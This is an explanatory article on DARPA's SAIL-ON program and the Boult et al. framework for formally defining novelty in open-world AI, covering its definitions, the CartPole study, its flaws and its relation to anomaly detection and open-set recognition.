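# DARPA SAIL-ON's formal theory of novelty and the Boult et al. framework

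## What SAIL-ON was and why it needed a definition of novelty

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was a research program on AI systems that meet situations their designers did not foresee. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for long-range research, ran it from 2019 to 2023. Ten of its sixteen teams built such systems and the other six tested them. To test how well a system copes with something new, the teams had to decide what counts as new, and the field had no agreed way to do so. A working group within the program therefore tried to define novelty formally, and produced a mathematical framework and a list of eight kinds of novelty.

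### Closed and open worlds

An ordinary chess program works in a closed world. The board has 64 squares, the rules stay the same, and the programmers allowed for even very surprising moves. In an open world, things can happen that neither the designer nor the training data covered. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle built to work near the surface along a coast. Its control software is reliable there, but in a different region unfamiliar kelp can foul its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and strong currents may drag it off course. Near a volcanic vent, it may meet upward currents and chemical reactions that degrade its batteries.

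Langley turns the example into a task with inputs and an output. The inputs are an agent, expertise that serves it well enough in some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse. The agent has to work out when the changes happened and what revised expertise would bring its performance back. ("Agent" covers any system that takes in observations and acts on them. For an image classifier, the action is simply naming a class.)

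The words "limited experience" rule out the usual remedies. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can need millions of runs, far more than a vehicle on the sea floor can make. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) also excludes the method used for self-driving cars, where a fleet collects data, developers retrain the software and every car receives the new version. An open-world agent has to adapt by itself while it is working.

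### The program

DARPA announced SAIL-ON on 14 February 2019. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the program manager, Ted Senator, asked readers to imagine the rules of chess changing in the middle of a game. The board might grow, rooks might start moving like bishops, or the aim might become capturing all of the opponent's pawns. DARPA believed that the AI systems of the time could not adapt to such a change and would keep applying outdated techniques until somebody retrained them. This mattered to the military because Senator thought it impractical to collect as much training data for vehicles travelling off-road in hostile territory as self-driving cars had, which had learned from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules.

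The call for proposals followed on 15 March. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), solicitation number HR001119S0038, set out 42 months of work in three phases and three goals:

1. develop scientific principles to quantify and characterize novelty in open worlds;
2. create AI systems that act appropriately and effectively there;
3. demonstrate and evaluate those systems in several domains, including a military one.

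A domain is one task setting, such as a board game or a collection of images. The design teams would build the agents, and each agent had to operate in several domains. Each evaluation team would write a "novelty generator" for a single domain. This software alters the domain in ways the agents have not encountered. A government team would independently check the results and prepare the military application.

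DARPA wanted agents to do three things, which SAIL-ON researchers came to call detection, characterization and accommodation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles keep their usual range. When the range increases, an agent not designed to handle novelty keeps sending aircraft and losing them. Detection would mean noticing that something has changed, characterization would mean working out that the missiles now reach further, and accommodation would mean replanning the route.

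An agent can succeed at only part of this. Chadwick and colleagues give half a point to an agent that does not destroy the target but loses no aircraft within the time limit. They reason that such an agent detected the novelty but characterized it only well enough to justify aborting.

### One trial, step by step

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes a test procedure that works in any domain. Its unit is the instance, such as one game. Before the trial, the agent trains only on normal instances. During the trial, it works through a sequence of instances in a fixed order, with one attempt at each. The sequence starts with normal instances, and the agent doesn't know how many there will be. At some point the evaluators switch, unannounced, to an altered version of the domain, which they use until the trial ends.

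After each instance, the evaluators record the agent's performance and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. An estimate above a threshold that the agent has reported counts as an alarm. At the end of each trial, the evaluators return the agent to its initial state so that nothing it learned carries over to the next. In the Monopoly tests described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), a trial was 100 games against three opponents programmed by the evaluators. The novelty appeared in one game and remained in all later games.

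Detection is awkward to score. Pinto and colleagues point out that an agent that always reports novelty and one that never does both get 0.5 on balanced accuracy, a standard measure that averages the success rates on normal and altered instances, even though neither has detected anything. Plain accuracy can be worse, because an agent that raises the alarm from the start scores very well if a trial contains few normal instances. They therefore counted a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raised an alarm after the switch to altered instances and none before it. For those trials, they also counted how many altered instances went by before the alarm.

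To score adaptation, the evaluators run a baseline agent through the same trial. This is a state-of-the-art system for the normal domain, with no means of adapting to novelty. Typically both agents do worse after the switch. The baseline stays down, while a good SAIL-ON agent recovers. Holder and colleagues give two formulas for the comparison:

- Novelty reaction performance = (SAIL-ON agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before the change)
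- Performance task improvement = (SAIL-ON agent's performance after the change) / (SAIL-ON agent's performance after the change + baseline's performance after the change)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline wins 60 percent of its games before the change and 20 percent afterwards, and that the SAIL-ON agent wins 45 percent afterwards. Novelty reaction performance is 45/60, or 0.75, so the agent wins three quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. Performance task improvement is 45/(45 + 20), or about 0.69, and any value above 0.5 means that the agent is beating the baseline in the altered world. The evaluators also computed both figures over the first tenth of the altered instances to see how fast an agent recovered.

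### The firewall

Such tests mean little if the designers know the novelties in advance. Holder and colleagues note that before SAIL-ON, the people who built an agent had often evaluated it too, so the novelties in the test were not truly unanticipated. DARPA put a firewall between the two groups. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who were on one of the design teams, report that the evaluators gave them a very small set of example novelties of different types, then tested the agents on others they had not revealed. Testing each agent in several domains served the same purpose by discouraging designers from tuning an agent to one game.

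Holder and colleagues concede that hiding the novelties makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify the results, but they consider the separation essential.

### Where the first definition ran out

The firewall also made the results depend heavily on the evaluators' judgment. Every detection score treats an alarm before the switch as a mistake and an alarm after it as a success. If the evaluators' change is too trivial to count as a novelty, an agent that sensibly raises no alarm fails the trial. The designers, meanwhile, had to build agents to report novelty without seeing which changes the evaluators would call novel, so both groups needed the same definition in advance.

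DARPA's solicitation defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". On the next page, the assumptions are those "in an agent's model of the external world", and a little further down they are assumptions about the world, meaning a specified domain such as chess. A situation can be novel under one of these wordings but not another. For example, a designer may assume there is no wind and never represent wind in the software. If wind then starts to blow, it violates the designer's assumption, but whether it violates an assumption in the agent's model depends on how generously one reads "implicit".

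The definition also sets no minimum size for a difference to count as novel. Chadwick and colleagues imagine an agent whose world model gives missiles a maximum range of 50 km, and which then meets one that flies 51 km. That is technically novel, but anyone would expect such a small variation in the real world, and it would probably make no difference to the mission.

Monopoly provides a neater example. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025), an account of the Monopoly test platform written while the program was still running, calls DARPA's definition good but very broad. Normally a player must own every property of one color before building houses on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, make up one color group. If Boardwalk alone is repainted lime green, a color no other property has, a player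 who buys either property can build on it without owning the other. If both are repainted lime green, the game plays exactly as before. Both changes violate an assumption about which colors exist, but only the first gives an agent a reason to play differently. The definition does not help decide whether an agent that ignores the second has failed.

Musliner and colleagues found something similar in a Minecraft-based domain, where a new kind of axe let agents break trees into logs with less effort. An agent that already held the axe should use it, but one that had only the recipe should ignore it, because making the axe took more effort than it could save in one game. Their slide headed "Formal Definition of Novelty" begins with "I know it when I see it, because I haven't seen it before."

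### Comparing novelties across domains

Even if each evaluation team had settled such cases sensibly for its own domain, the program needed their answers to be consistent with each other, and the domains had little in common. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the Minecraft tasks, in which the agent starts in a walled field with five trees and a crafting table, and has to cut wood, tap a tree for rubber and build a pogo stick. In image recognition, the system only labels pictures. It is far from obvious which change to CartPole would be as large as adding a third die to Monopoly, or whether such a comparison even makes sense.

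Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, report that the teams graded their novelties as easy, medium or hard to detect and accommodate, and argue that the program's structure called for comparisons between domains. The Monopoly results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* suggest that those grades could mean little even within one domain. The agent in that study won about 76 percent of its games without novelty. Against one category of novelty, it won 75 percent at the easy grade, 78 percent at medium and 82 percent at hard, so the grade was no guide to how much the change hurt its play. "Hard" may have described how difficult the change was to notice, since the agent's detection score fell from 52 percent at the easy grade to 32 percent at the other two.

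Agents also needed a shared set of categories to characterize novelty. In the program's final phase, they had to report what kind of novelty they had met, in a language agreed between the design and evaluation teams. DARPA had anticipated at least part of this need. Its solicitation lists an "accurate and accepted theory of novelty" as an explicit goal, including quantitative measures of the difficulty that a novelty causes for AI systems. Langley also called for a theory in 2019, arguing that it would help researchers develop methods suited to different types of change and form hypotheses about which methods would work.

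### The Novelty Working Group

The program's Novelty Working Group took on this job. Its charge was to develop viable theories for the study of novelty in AI, according to *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and Scheirer, 2024). Its members came from universities, research institutes and companies, and from both sides of the firewall. They included Mayank Kejriwal, who worked on the Monopoly test platform, and David Musliner, whose team built agents.

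One product was the mathematical framework that Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* at AAAI, a large AI conference. They write that they had seen at first hand the trouble caused by ill-specified novelty problems and inconsistent terms, and that they found no consistent definition despite decades of work and thousands of papers. Their opening questions concern cases that DARPA's wording doesn't settle. Is a noticeable change a novelty if it has no effect on the agent's performance? Is a change a novelty if it affects performance but the agent cannot directly perceive it? Is a strange input novel if it comes from a random sensor error and the world hasn't changed?

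Boult and Scheirer's book, which Springer published with a 2024 copyright date, grew out of this work. The opening chapter covers the framework, and later chapters apply it to two versions of CartPole, image classification, handwriting recognition, written text and Monopoly. Each of these later chapters builds a theory for its own domain and tests the theory's predictions by experiment. The preface makes the sweeping claim that AI systems "cannot manage novelty in the environment they were designed for", and cites as evidence that no safe self-driving cars were on the market in 2023. Because that evidence is from 2023, the claim may not hold for later systems.

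The group's other product was the novelty hierarchy, the list of eight kinds of novelty. DARPA included a prototype in the solicitation, warned that some levels might be missing, redundant or in the wrong order, and invited proposers to correct it. The hierarchy sorts novelties by which part of the world changes, while the framework measures how far a state of the world differs from everything the agent has encountered.

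## How Boult et al. define novelty

Boult et al. call a state of the world novel if it differs enough from every state the agent has met before. Most of their paper is about making "state", "differs" and "enough" precise. The right definitions vary from task to task, so the paper provides a template that yields a theory of novelty for a task once it is filled in. Changing a single threshold gives a different theory, so every task has infinitely many possible theories.

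### From the world to the agent

The world state, w_t, is a list of numbers that describes the relevant part of the world at time t, including things the agent cannot sense. The agent receives only an observation, x_t = P(w_t). P is the perceptual operator, which covers the sensors and any processing before the data reach the agent. An observation usually has fewer numbers than the world state, and never more, so different world states can produce the same observation.

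The agent also has an internal state, s_t. At each step, a state recognition function takes the new observation and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action: f_t(x_t, s_(t−1)) = (s_t, a_t). The action then affects the next world state, although the world may also change for reasons nobody modeled. The designer can reserve a set of internal states, N, for signaling novelty. N may be empty, in which case the agent can never report a novelty.

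The experience tensor, E_t, is the record of all world states the agent has met up to time t. It is separate from the agent's memory, so a state the agent has forgotten still counts as experienced. Only an oracle, an evaluator with access to the true world state, can consult it.

Two dissimilarity functions measure how much states differ. D_w compares two world states, and D_o compares what the agent would observe in them. Both return a non-negative number, but neither has to be a mathematical distance. Two different states can have a dissimilarity of zero if the difference doesn't matter for the task, and the result may depend on which state comes first. Boult and colleagues chose this looser measure because human judgments of similarity do not follow the rules of distance. Each function has a threshold, δ_w or δ_o, above which a difference counts as novel.

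### The three basic definitions

Writing w′ for the new state, the definitions are:

- World novelty: the minimum of D_w(w, w′), over all w in E_(t−1), is greater than δ_w.
- Observation novelty: the minimum of D_o(w, w′), over all w in E_(t−1), is greater than δ_o.
- Agent novelty: the agent cannot match the observation to any of its internal states, or enters a state in N.

Because of the minimum, one sufficiently similar past state makes the new state familiar. The record stops at t−1 because the new state would otherwise match itself. World novelty can also cover a change in probabilities, such as a die becoming loaded, if the world state includes them. An agent that confidently mistakes something new for something familiar has no agent novelty.

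An invented example shows how one of the three can occur without the others. A program controls a boiler. The world state has two variables, water temperature in °C and limescale thickness in millimeters, but the program receives only the temperature. So far the boiler has been in three states: (60, 1), (65, 1) and (70, 2). D_w is the difference in temperature plus ten times the difference in limescale thickness, D_o is the difference in temperature alone, and both thresholds are 10. The program reports a novelty whenever the temperature is below 58 or above 85.

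| New state | Smallest D_w | Smallest D_o | Program reports novelty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 2) | 20 | 20 | yes | unanimous |
| (82, 2) | 12 | 12 | no | ignored |
| (65, 5) | 35 | 0 | no | imperceptible and ignored |
| (56, 1) | 4 | 4 | yes | faux |

The last column uses the paper's names for the combinations. A unanimous novelty is novel in all three senses. An imperceptible novelty is a world novelty that is not an observation novelty. In an ignored novelty, the world or the observation is novel, but the agent reports no novelty. In a faux novelty, the world is not novel, but the observation is or the agent reports novelty.

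A faulty sensor can also produce faux novelty. If the water is at 65 degrees and the thermometer briefly shows 95, the observation is novel although nothing has happened to the boiler. However, the framework includes the settings of the sensing hardware in the world state, so the fault also changes the world state. The novelty counts as faux only if D_w gives little or no weight to the thermometer's condition.

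### Adding regret

Boult and colleagues use regret to judge whether a novelty matters. Regret is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action. World regret is measured against the best action given the full world state, while observation regret is measured against the best action given only what the agent could observe. Agent regret is the agent's own estimate of its regret.

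Suppose that in state (65, 5) the thick limescale will make the heating element burn out. Keeping the heating on has a loss of 10 and switching it off has a loss of 2, so the world regret of heating is 8. The observation regret is 0, because 65 degrees is an ordinary reading and heating was the best choice based on the reading alone.

The paper calls a novelty a nuisance novelty when world regret and observation regret "significantly disagree", as they do here. They would also disagree if a program switched off the heating for no visible reason, because observation regret would be high and there would be no world regret. If the element could tolerate the limescale, heating would cause neither kind of regret. The novelty would then be managed, which is the paper's term for a world novelty with minimal regret.

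A table in the paper combines these distinctions. World, observation and agent novelty can each be present or absent, which gives eight rows. World regret and observation regret can each be above or below a threshold, which gives four columns. The two columns in which only one regret is above the threshold have identical labels, so the version below merges them.

| World / observation / agent novelty | Both regrets high | Regrets disagree | Both regrets low |
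|---|---|---|---|
| yes / yes / yes | unanimous with regret | unanimous nuisance | unanimous managed |
| yes / yes / no | ignored | ignored nuisance | ignored managed |
| yes / no / yes | imperceptible | imperceptible nuisance | managed imperceptible |
| yes / no / no | imperceptible ignored | imperceptible ignored nuisance | managed imperceptible |
| no / yes / yes | faux | faux nuisance | managed faux |
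| no / yes / no | faux ignored | faux ignored nuisance | managed faux |
| no / no / yes | faux | faux nuisance | managed faux |
| no / no / no | no novelty | no novelty nuisance | no novelty |

Boult et al. use the table to answer the questions that open their paper. A noticeable change that doesn't affect performance is a managed novelty. A harmful change that the agent cannot perceive is an imperceptible novelty, and a random sensor error is a faux novelty.

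### The CartPole study

Boult and colleagues tried the template on CartPole, the pole-balancing problem. By default, gravity is 9.8, the cart's mass is 1.0, the pole's length is 1.0 and its mass per unit length is 0.1. A push has a force of 10.0, and no other sideways force acts on the cart. The agent observes only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. It fails if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center.

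The simplest dissimilarity function would be the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The authors rejected it because the result depends on the choice of units, and because it takes no account of how much each variable affects what happens next. It would also treat the same CartPole world as changed whenever the pole started at a different angle. They used prediction error instead:

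D_o(w, w′) = average of [P(T(M(w, x), a\*)) − P(T(M(w′, x), a\*))]²

Here w is the old world and w′ the new one. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run an agent that is optimal in the old world inside the new world, and collect the observations x that it meets.
2. For each x, set both worlds to match it while leaving their hidden values, such as gravity, as they were. This is the function M.
3. Apply the same push, a\*, to both. It is the push that would be best in the old world. The function T gives the next state of each world.
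4. Compare the two observations that follow, then average over all steps and starting positions.

The result measures how badly an agent predicts the new world when it expects the old one. The world version, D_w, is the same except that it compares full states.

The agent in the experiment simulates both pushes one step ahead and picks the one that should leave the pole closest to upright. It never updates its assumptions about the world. The results are averages over 20 random starts, with initial positions and velocities between −0.05 and 0.05.

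When they changed the force of a push, dissimilarity rose with the size of the change, but performance hardly changed. The agent kept predicting the wrong outcome and still balanced the pole. It did worse only when a push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it instantly threw the pole past the limit. They also report that wrong assumptions about gravity or pole length did no harm. This is probably because the agent has only two actions. A wrong estimate of the push force changes how far it expects the pole to move, but seldom changes which direction it judges better.

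An unexpected sideways force does change which direction is better to push. Dissimilarity rose again, and this time performance fell as the force grew. Above 10, the sideways force exceeds the agent's own push, and the pole falls whatever the agent does.

A changed push force is therefore a novelty in both the world and the observations, and it is managed. Whether it is unanimous or ignored depends on whether the agent reports it. Boult et al. also imagine a second cart and pole that the agent cannot see and that never affect the first. A change to the hidden pole would be imperceptible and managed. But if the evaluators also counted a failure to report the change as a loss, world regret would rise while observation regret stayed the same, and the change would become a nuisance novelty. SAIL-ON did score detection, so its scoring could make a harmless change a nuisance novelty.

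The push force is hidden from the agent but is still an observation novelty, because it visibly changes how the cart and pole move. The limescale in the boiler was imperceptible only because D_o compared single readings. Limescale slows heating, so a D_o based on predicting the next reading could detect it.

### Problems with the definitions

Boult et al. published this six-page paper in AAAI's "Blue Sky" track, which is for early ideas, so some imprecision is to be expected. Some of the errors are easy to fix. The formula for agent novelty, f_t(x) = N, sets a function's output, which is a state paired with an action, equal to a set of states. The new internal state should instead be a member of N, as the paper states earlier. The symbol a\* stands both for the best action in the old world and for the best action given the current observation. Boult et al. measure a novelty's impact as the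 regret of a\*, which would always be zero if both uses meant the same action.

The definition of "managed" novelty differs from the table in two ways. It covers only world novelties, but the table has three "managed faux" entries, where the world is not novel. It also uses agent regret, while the table uses the other two kinds of regret. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2021) resolved the first difference in *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* by applying "managed" to any novelty with minimal impact on performance.

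Low regret does not always mean good performance, because regret counts only avoidable loss. When the sideways force in CartPole exceeds 10, the pole will fall whatever the agent does. An agent that makes the best available pushes until then has no regret, because no other agent could have done better, so the definition classes the novelty as "managed".

Another problem is that a state stops being novel once the agent has met it, because it then belongs to the experience tensor, whereas a SAIL-ON change lasts until the end of the trial. The mismatch is extreme in CartPole because the dissimilarity between any two states of the same world is zero. After a single 0.02-second step in the altered world, every later state matches the record perfectly, so none is novel. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck,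 2023) points to the same feature when it contrasts novelty that occurs at a point in time with a lasting difference between two environments.

One fix is to compare new states only with experience from before the change. The formal definitions do not include this restriction, but the paper hints at it when it mentions comparison with "the experience of some non-novel worlds", and the CartPole study in effect applies it by comparing an old world with a new one.

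Under these definitions, gradual change may never count as novel. Suppose the boiler stays at 70 degrees while its limescale grows from 2 to 5 millimeters, half a millimeter at a time. Each new state has a D_w of 5 from the one before, which is under the threshold of 10, so no state is novel. If the limescale had jumped straight to 5 millimeters, the same final state would have been a world novelty. Always comparing new states with the original experience would solve this too.

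### Choosing the functions and thresholds

The largest difficulty is that what counts as a novelty depends on D and δ. In the Monopoly game where the evaluators repaint both Boardwalk and Park Place, the change is a managed novelty if D_w measures appearance, but has a dissimilarity of zero and is not a novelty if D_w measures the effect on the rules. Both answers are reasonable, and the template allows both, but it requires the evaluators to state their choice, unlike DARPA's wording.

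Some of the same researchers later made this criticism. Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, call the 2021 paper "a nice start" but object that it was not operational and ignored random variation. They write that it declared thresholds without any meaningful discussion of how to set them, and that comparing each new state with every past one takes too much computation to be practical.

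Boult et al. therefore estimated thresholds from data. They ran 3,000 normal trials, took the most extreme values of each measurement, and fitted a Weibull distribution, a curve used to model rare extremes such as 100-year floods. The curve gives a threshold that only a chosen share of those extremes, say 1 percent, would exceed. This replaces a guess about δ with a choice of error rate, which is easier to justify. Somebody still has to choose what to measure. In their tests, the evaluators defined D_w and D_o without telling the agent's designers how, so the designers had to build their own dissimilarity functions.

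They also tried to define "significantly disagree" precisely. In their version, a nuisance novelty occurs when the agent's regret stays within two standard deviations of its normal average while world regret does not. This is narrower than the 2021 definition because it covers the case where the agent performs as usual and the oracle records a loss, but not the reverse.

Other researchers define nuisance novelty differently. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022), Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues use the term mainly for novelty that is irrelevant to the task, such as a dancer wearing a shirt of a color the system has never seen. If the system labels the dancer correctly despite the shirt, both regrets are low, and the novelty counts as managed in the 2021 table. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos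 and colleagues define nuisance novelty as novelty that never helps the agent find a shorter plan than it already had and does not stop it from completing the task. Success on "nuisance novelties" in one paper may therefore be almost the opposite of success on them in another.

### Claimed benefits and a prediction

Boult and colleagues claim three benefits for their approach. Formalizing a problem forces researchers to specify each element or leave it out on purpose, which can expose gaps in their understanding. It also gives them a common language for comparing models of novelty across problems, and it lets them predict where experiments will run into difficulty.

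The CartPole study supports the first claim fairly well. Without separate measures of dissimilarity and regret, researchers could easily have assumed that a large change in the push force must be a hard test for the agent. The second claim is less well supported, given what happened to "nuisance novelty".

Boult et al. make a general prediction that novelty will be harder to deal with when world dissimilarity and observation dissimilarity disagree. This can happen when the change involves variables the agent cannot observe, or when an image could correctly have many labels but the evaluators assign only one. Boult et al. expect particular difficulty if that label refers to something small in the picture, for example when a photograph of a street is labeled only "bird".

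The CartPole experiments do not test this prediction, because both plotted changes are novel in the world and in the observations. "Harder" can also mean harder to detect or harder to perform well under, and the imagined second pole shows the difference. In that example, the two dissimilarities disagree completely and the agent cannot detect the change, yet it can balance its own pole as well as before. The prediction is plausible for detection, but it holds for performance only when the hidden part of the world affects the task.

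## How the definitions relate to anomaly detection and open-set recognition

Researchers were building systems to spot unfamiliar inputs long before SAIL-ON. Boult and colleagues wanted their framework to cover the theories behind this work, and they name reviews of novelty detection from 2003 and 2014, a 2013 theory of open-set recognition and its 2015 extension. In their conference paper, they translate only a small part of this work into the framework's terms. For open-set classification, they treat the class that the classifier reports as the agent's action. Translating the rest requires applying the definitions, and some of the older theories fit much better than others.

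### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that are rare or unlikely given normal data. The reviews, by Markou and Singh (2003) and by Pimentel and colleagues (2014), cover many of the same methods under the name "novelty detection". One of the simplest measures how far a new input lies from its nearest neighbor in the past data. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, writes the anomaly score as

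A(x_q) = minimum of d(x_q, x), over all x in D

where x_q is the new input, D is the past data and d is a distance. With a threshold added, this is the definition of observation novelty in different letters. The detector and the definition agree exactly if the detector uses D_o as its distance and δ_o as its threshold, and has stored every past observation. Real agents fall short of this. Boult and colleagues note that agents rarely store all their inputs, and that an agent has no access to the true D_o and can only approximate it.

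A reading can be rare without being novel, however. Suppose a boiler has reached 95 degrees once in three years and now does so again. The second reading is anomalous because it is rare, but it isn't novel because the record already contains a match, so its nearest-neighbor score is zero. Averaging the distance to several neighbors, say five, is a common way to make the detector more robust, but it gives the repeat a high score because the other four neighbors are far away.

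Other detectors estimate a probability density p from the past data and flag inputs where p is low. A fixed dissimilarity function of two states cannot reproduce this, because how common a state is depends on the whole record. But Boult and colleagues let the function take the experience tensor as an extra input, so one could set D_o(w, w′) = 1/p(x′), where x′ is the observation of w′. This value does not depend on the past state w, so taking the minimum over past states changes nothing. The framework can include density methods only by no longer distinguishing rare states from new ones, because a state can now be novel even though an identical one is in the record, as with the second reading of 95 degrees.

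The density method can also miss an observation that the theory counts as novel. If an elevator has stopped equally often at floors 2 and 10 and nowhere else, a single bell curve fitted to its stops peaks at floor 6. The density method therefore scores a first stop at floor 6 as normal, but that stop is novel if D_o measures distance in floors and δ_o is below 4.

A third group of methods detects anomalies through a model's failures. In Dietterich's example, a neural network in a self-driving van of the early 1990s output both a steering angle and a reconstruction of the camera image. A poor reconstruction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable too. The CartPole study's dissimilarity function is similar in that it is also a prediction error.

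### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to reject inputs from classes that were not in its training data. Dietterich met this problem with a system that identified freshwater insects, which reveal what pollutants have been in a stream. The system was about 90 percent accurate on the 54 groups it had learned, but the United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. In 2011, Dietterich estimated that if the system was set to wrongly reject 20 percent of known specimens, it would wrongly accept 20 percent of unknown ones. These error rates made it unusable.

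A standard classifier divides all possible inputs among the known classes, including regions where it has seen no examples. Scheirer and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, measure the danger as open-space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, the region far from the training examples. S is a large ball containing both the training examples and the part of the open space that the classifier accepts. The risk R_O(f) is therefore the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. Training minimizes R_O(f) plus a constant times the ordinary error on the training data.

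In a hypothetical example, a classifier recognizes one species by its length. S runs from 0 to 20 millimeters, the training specimens cover 4 to 6 millimeters, and anything more than 1 millimeter outside that range is open space. A classifier that accepts everything above 3 millimeters accepts a 17-millimeter range, 13 millimeters of which are open space, so its risk is 13/17, or about 0.76. One that accepts only 3 to 8 millimeters has a risk of 1/5, although both classify every training specimen correctly.

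In the framework's terms, the open space is the set of inputs that would be observation novelties. A classifier that accepts one of them has ignored a novelty, so open-space risk is the fraction of the accepted region's volume where ignored novelties can occur. It does not measure the probability of encountering one.

The insect classifier also shows how the main kinds of error translate. Let D_w depend only on species and D_o on how the photographs look:

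- If a new species looks unlike all the known ones and the classifier rejects it, the novelty is unanimous.
- If the new species looks just like a known one, the novelty is imperceptible, and the classifier will probably ignore it as well.
- If the classifier rejects a blurred photograph of a known species, the novelty is faux, because the insect is familiar and only the image is strange.

An ignored novelty is easy to mistake for an imperceptible one. Dietterich reports that neural networks place many images of new classes among those of a known class, because they learn only the features that separate the known classes. A better classifier could detect the novelty if the new images differ visibly from the known ones, but otherwise detecting it would require a better sensor.

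A sound definition of novelty doesn't guarantee a working detector. Dietterich cites an experiment on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, with 80 known and 20 new classes. Each method was scored by the probability that it rates a random new-class image as more anomalous than a random known-class one, so guessing gives 0.5. A nearest-neighbor method applied to a neural network's learned features scored 0.44, worse than guessing.

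*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) added a step after rejection, in which someone labels the rejected inputs and the classifier learns the new classes. This step fits awkwardly into the framework. The first specimen of a new species is a world novelty, but the second is not, because the experience tensor already contains the first. If nobody has labeled the first specimen yet, the classifier should still reject the second, but the framework would count that correct rejection as a faux novelty. Adding specimens to the tensor only after they are labeled would solve the problem, but the tensor would then record what the agent has learned rather than what it has encountered.

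### Uncertain is not unknown

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that a classifier needs to do more than reject inputs it is unsure about or learn an extra "garbage" class for everything irrelevant, because "uncertain is not unknown" and unknown inputs need not look uncertain. A typical classifier spreads a total probability of 100 percent over the classes it knows. A photograph that could show either of two known species may get 50 percent for each, which makes it uncertain but not unknown. A leaf, which is none of the known species, may still get 99 percent for one of them because it lies far over on that species' side of every boundary. A garbage class helps only if the leaf resembles the garbage examples used in training.

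Uncertainty is still useful for detecting new classes. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the probability of the most likely class scored 0.67 as a signal, and the network's highest raw class score, before conversion to probabilities, scored 0.72. Both easily beat the nearest-neighbor method. Dietterich's explanation is that images of new classes activate fewer of the features the network has learned, so these signals detect missing familiar features rather than new ones. The network would still accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, but it might reject an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree. Dietterich expects models trained on much broader data to have better features for detecting new classes.

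### The handwriting study

Prijatelj and colleagues worked through the translation in detail for handwriting recognition. Their system had to transcribe a line of text, identify its writer and recognize the page's overall appearance, such as an antique background.

| Element of the framework | In the handwriting study |
|---|---|
| World | pages of handwritten documents |
| Observation | an image of the page, possibly reduced to features |
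| Experience | the training set, plus indirect information from validation data |
| World dissimilarity | based on the true labels: a character, writer or appearance not seen before |
| Observation dissimilarity | set by the agent's knowledge and design |
| World regret | transcription errors, or poor agreement between true and predicted labels |
| Observation regret | the agent's internal measure of loss |

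The study leaves out actions and the state recognition function because the system only outputs labels. Some of the entries also depart from the 2021 definitions. The study's "observation regret" is closer to agent regret, because it is the agent's own estimate. The study also calculates both dissimilarity and world regret from the same tally of correct and incorrect labels, which blurs the framework's distinction between the two.

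The data were English handwriting samples and French letters. A neural network with an extra class for novel characters transcribed the text. For writers and appearances, the system used Extreme Value Machines, classifiers that estimate how likely an input is to belong to each known class and reject it if the highest estimate is too low.

The transcriber got 94.9 percent of characters right and judged correctly whether a line contained a novel character 96.6 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the transcriber's training included crossed-out words and some accented French letters as examples of novelty, so the test partly measured how well it recognized a garbage class. With the features that detected new writers best, the system distinguished known from new writers with 87.5 percent accuracy, and it named the right writer or correctly answered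 "new" 65.2 percent of the time. For page appearance, the best figures were 63.9 percent for detecting novelty and 78.7 percent for naming the appearance.

A larger evaluation of about 55,000 tests followed the pattern of SAIL-ON's trials and used unknown writers, new pens or new backgrounds as novelties. The agent identified writers with 72.7 percent accuracy without novelty and 22.0 percent with it. In a small initial check of characterization, it also had trouble telling a new pen from a change in pen pressure.

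Prijatelj and colleagues conclude that their handwriting recognition tasks are feasible but leave much room for improvement. Using the framework required them to define what counted as novel in each task, but they could have run much the same experiments as an ordinary open-set study. Handwriting recognition makes little use of the parts of the framework that open-set recognition lacks.

### What the framework adds and what it lacks

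Those parts are hidden state, time, action and regret, and they matter more in games and control problems. An anomaly detector could detect that the push force in CartPole had changed, but it could not determine that this change is harmless while an unexpected sideways force is harmful, because the harm depends on what the agent does next.

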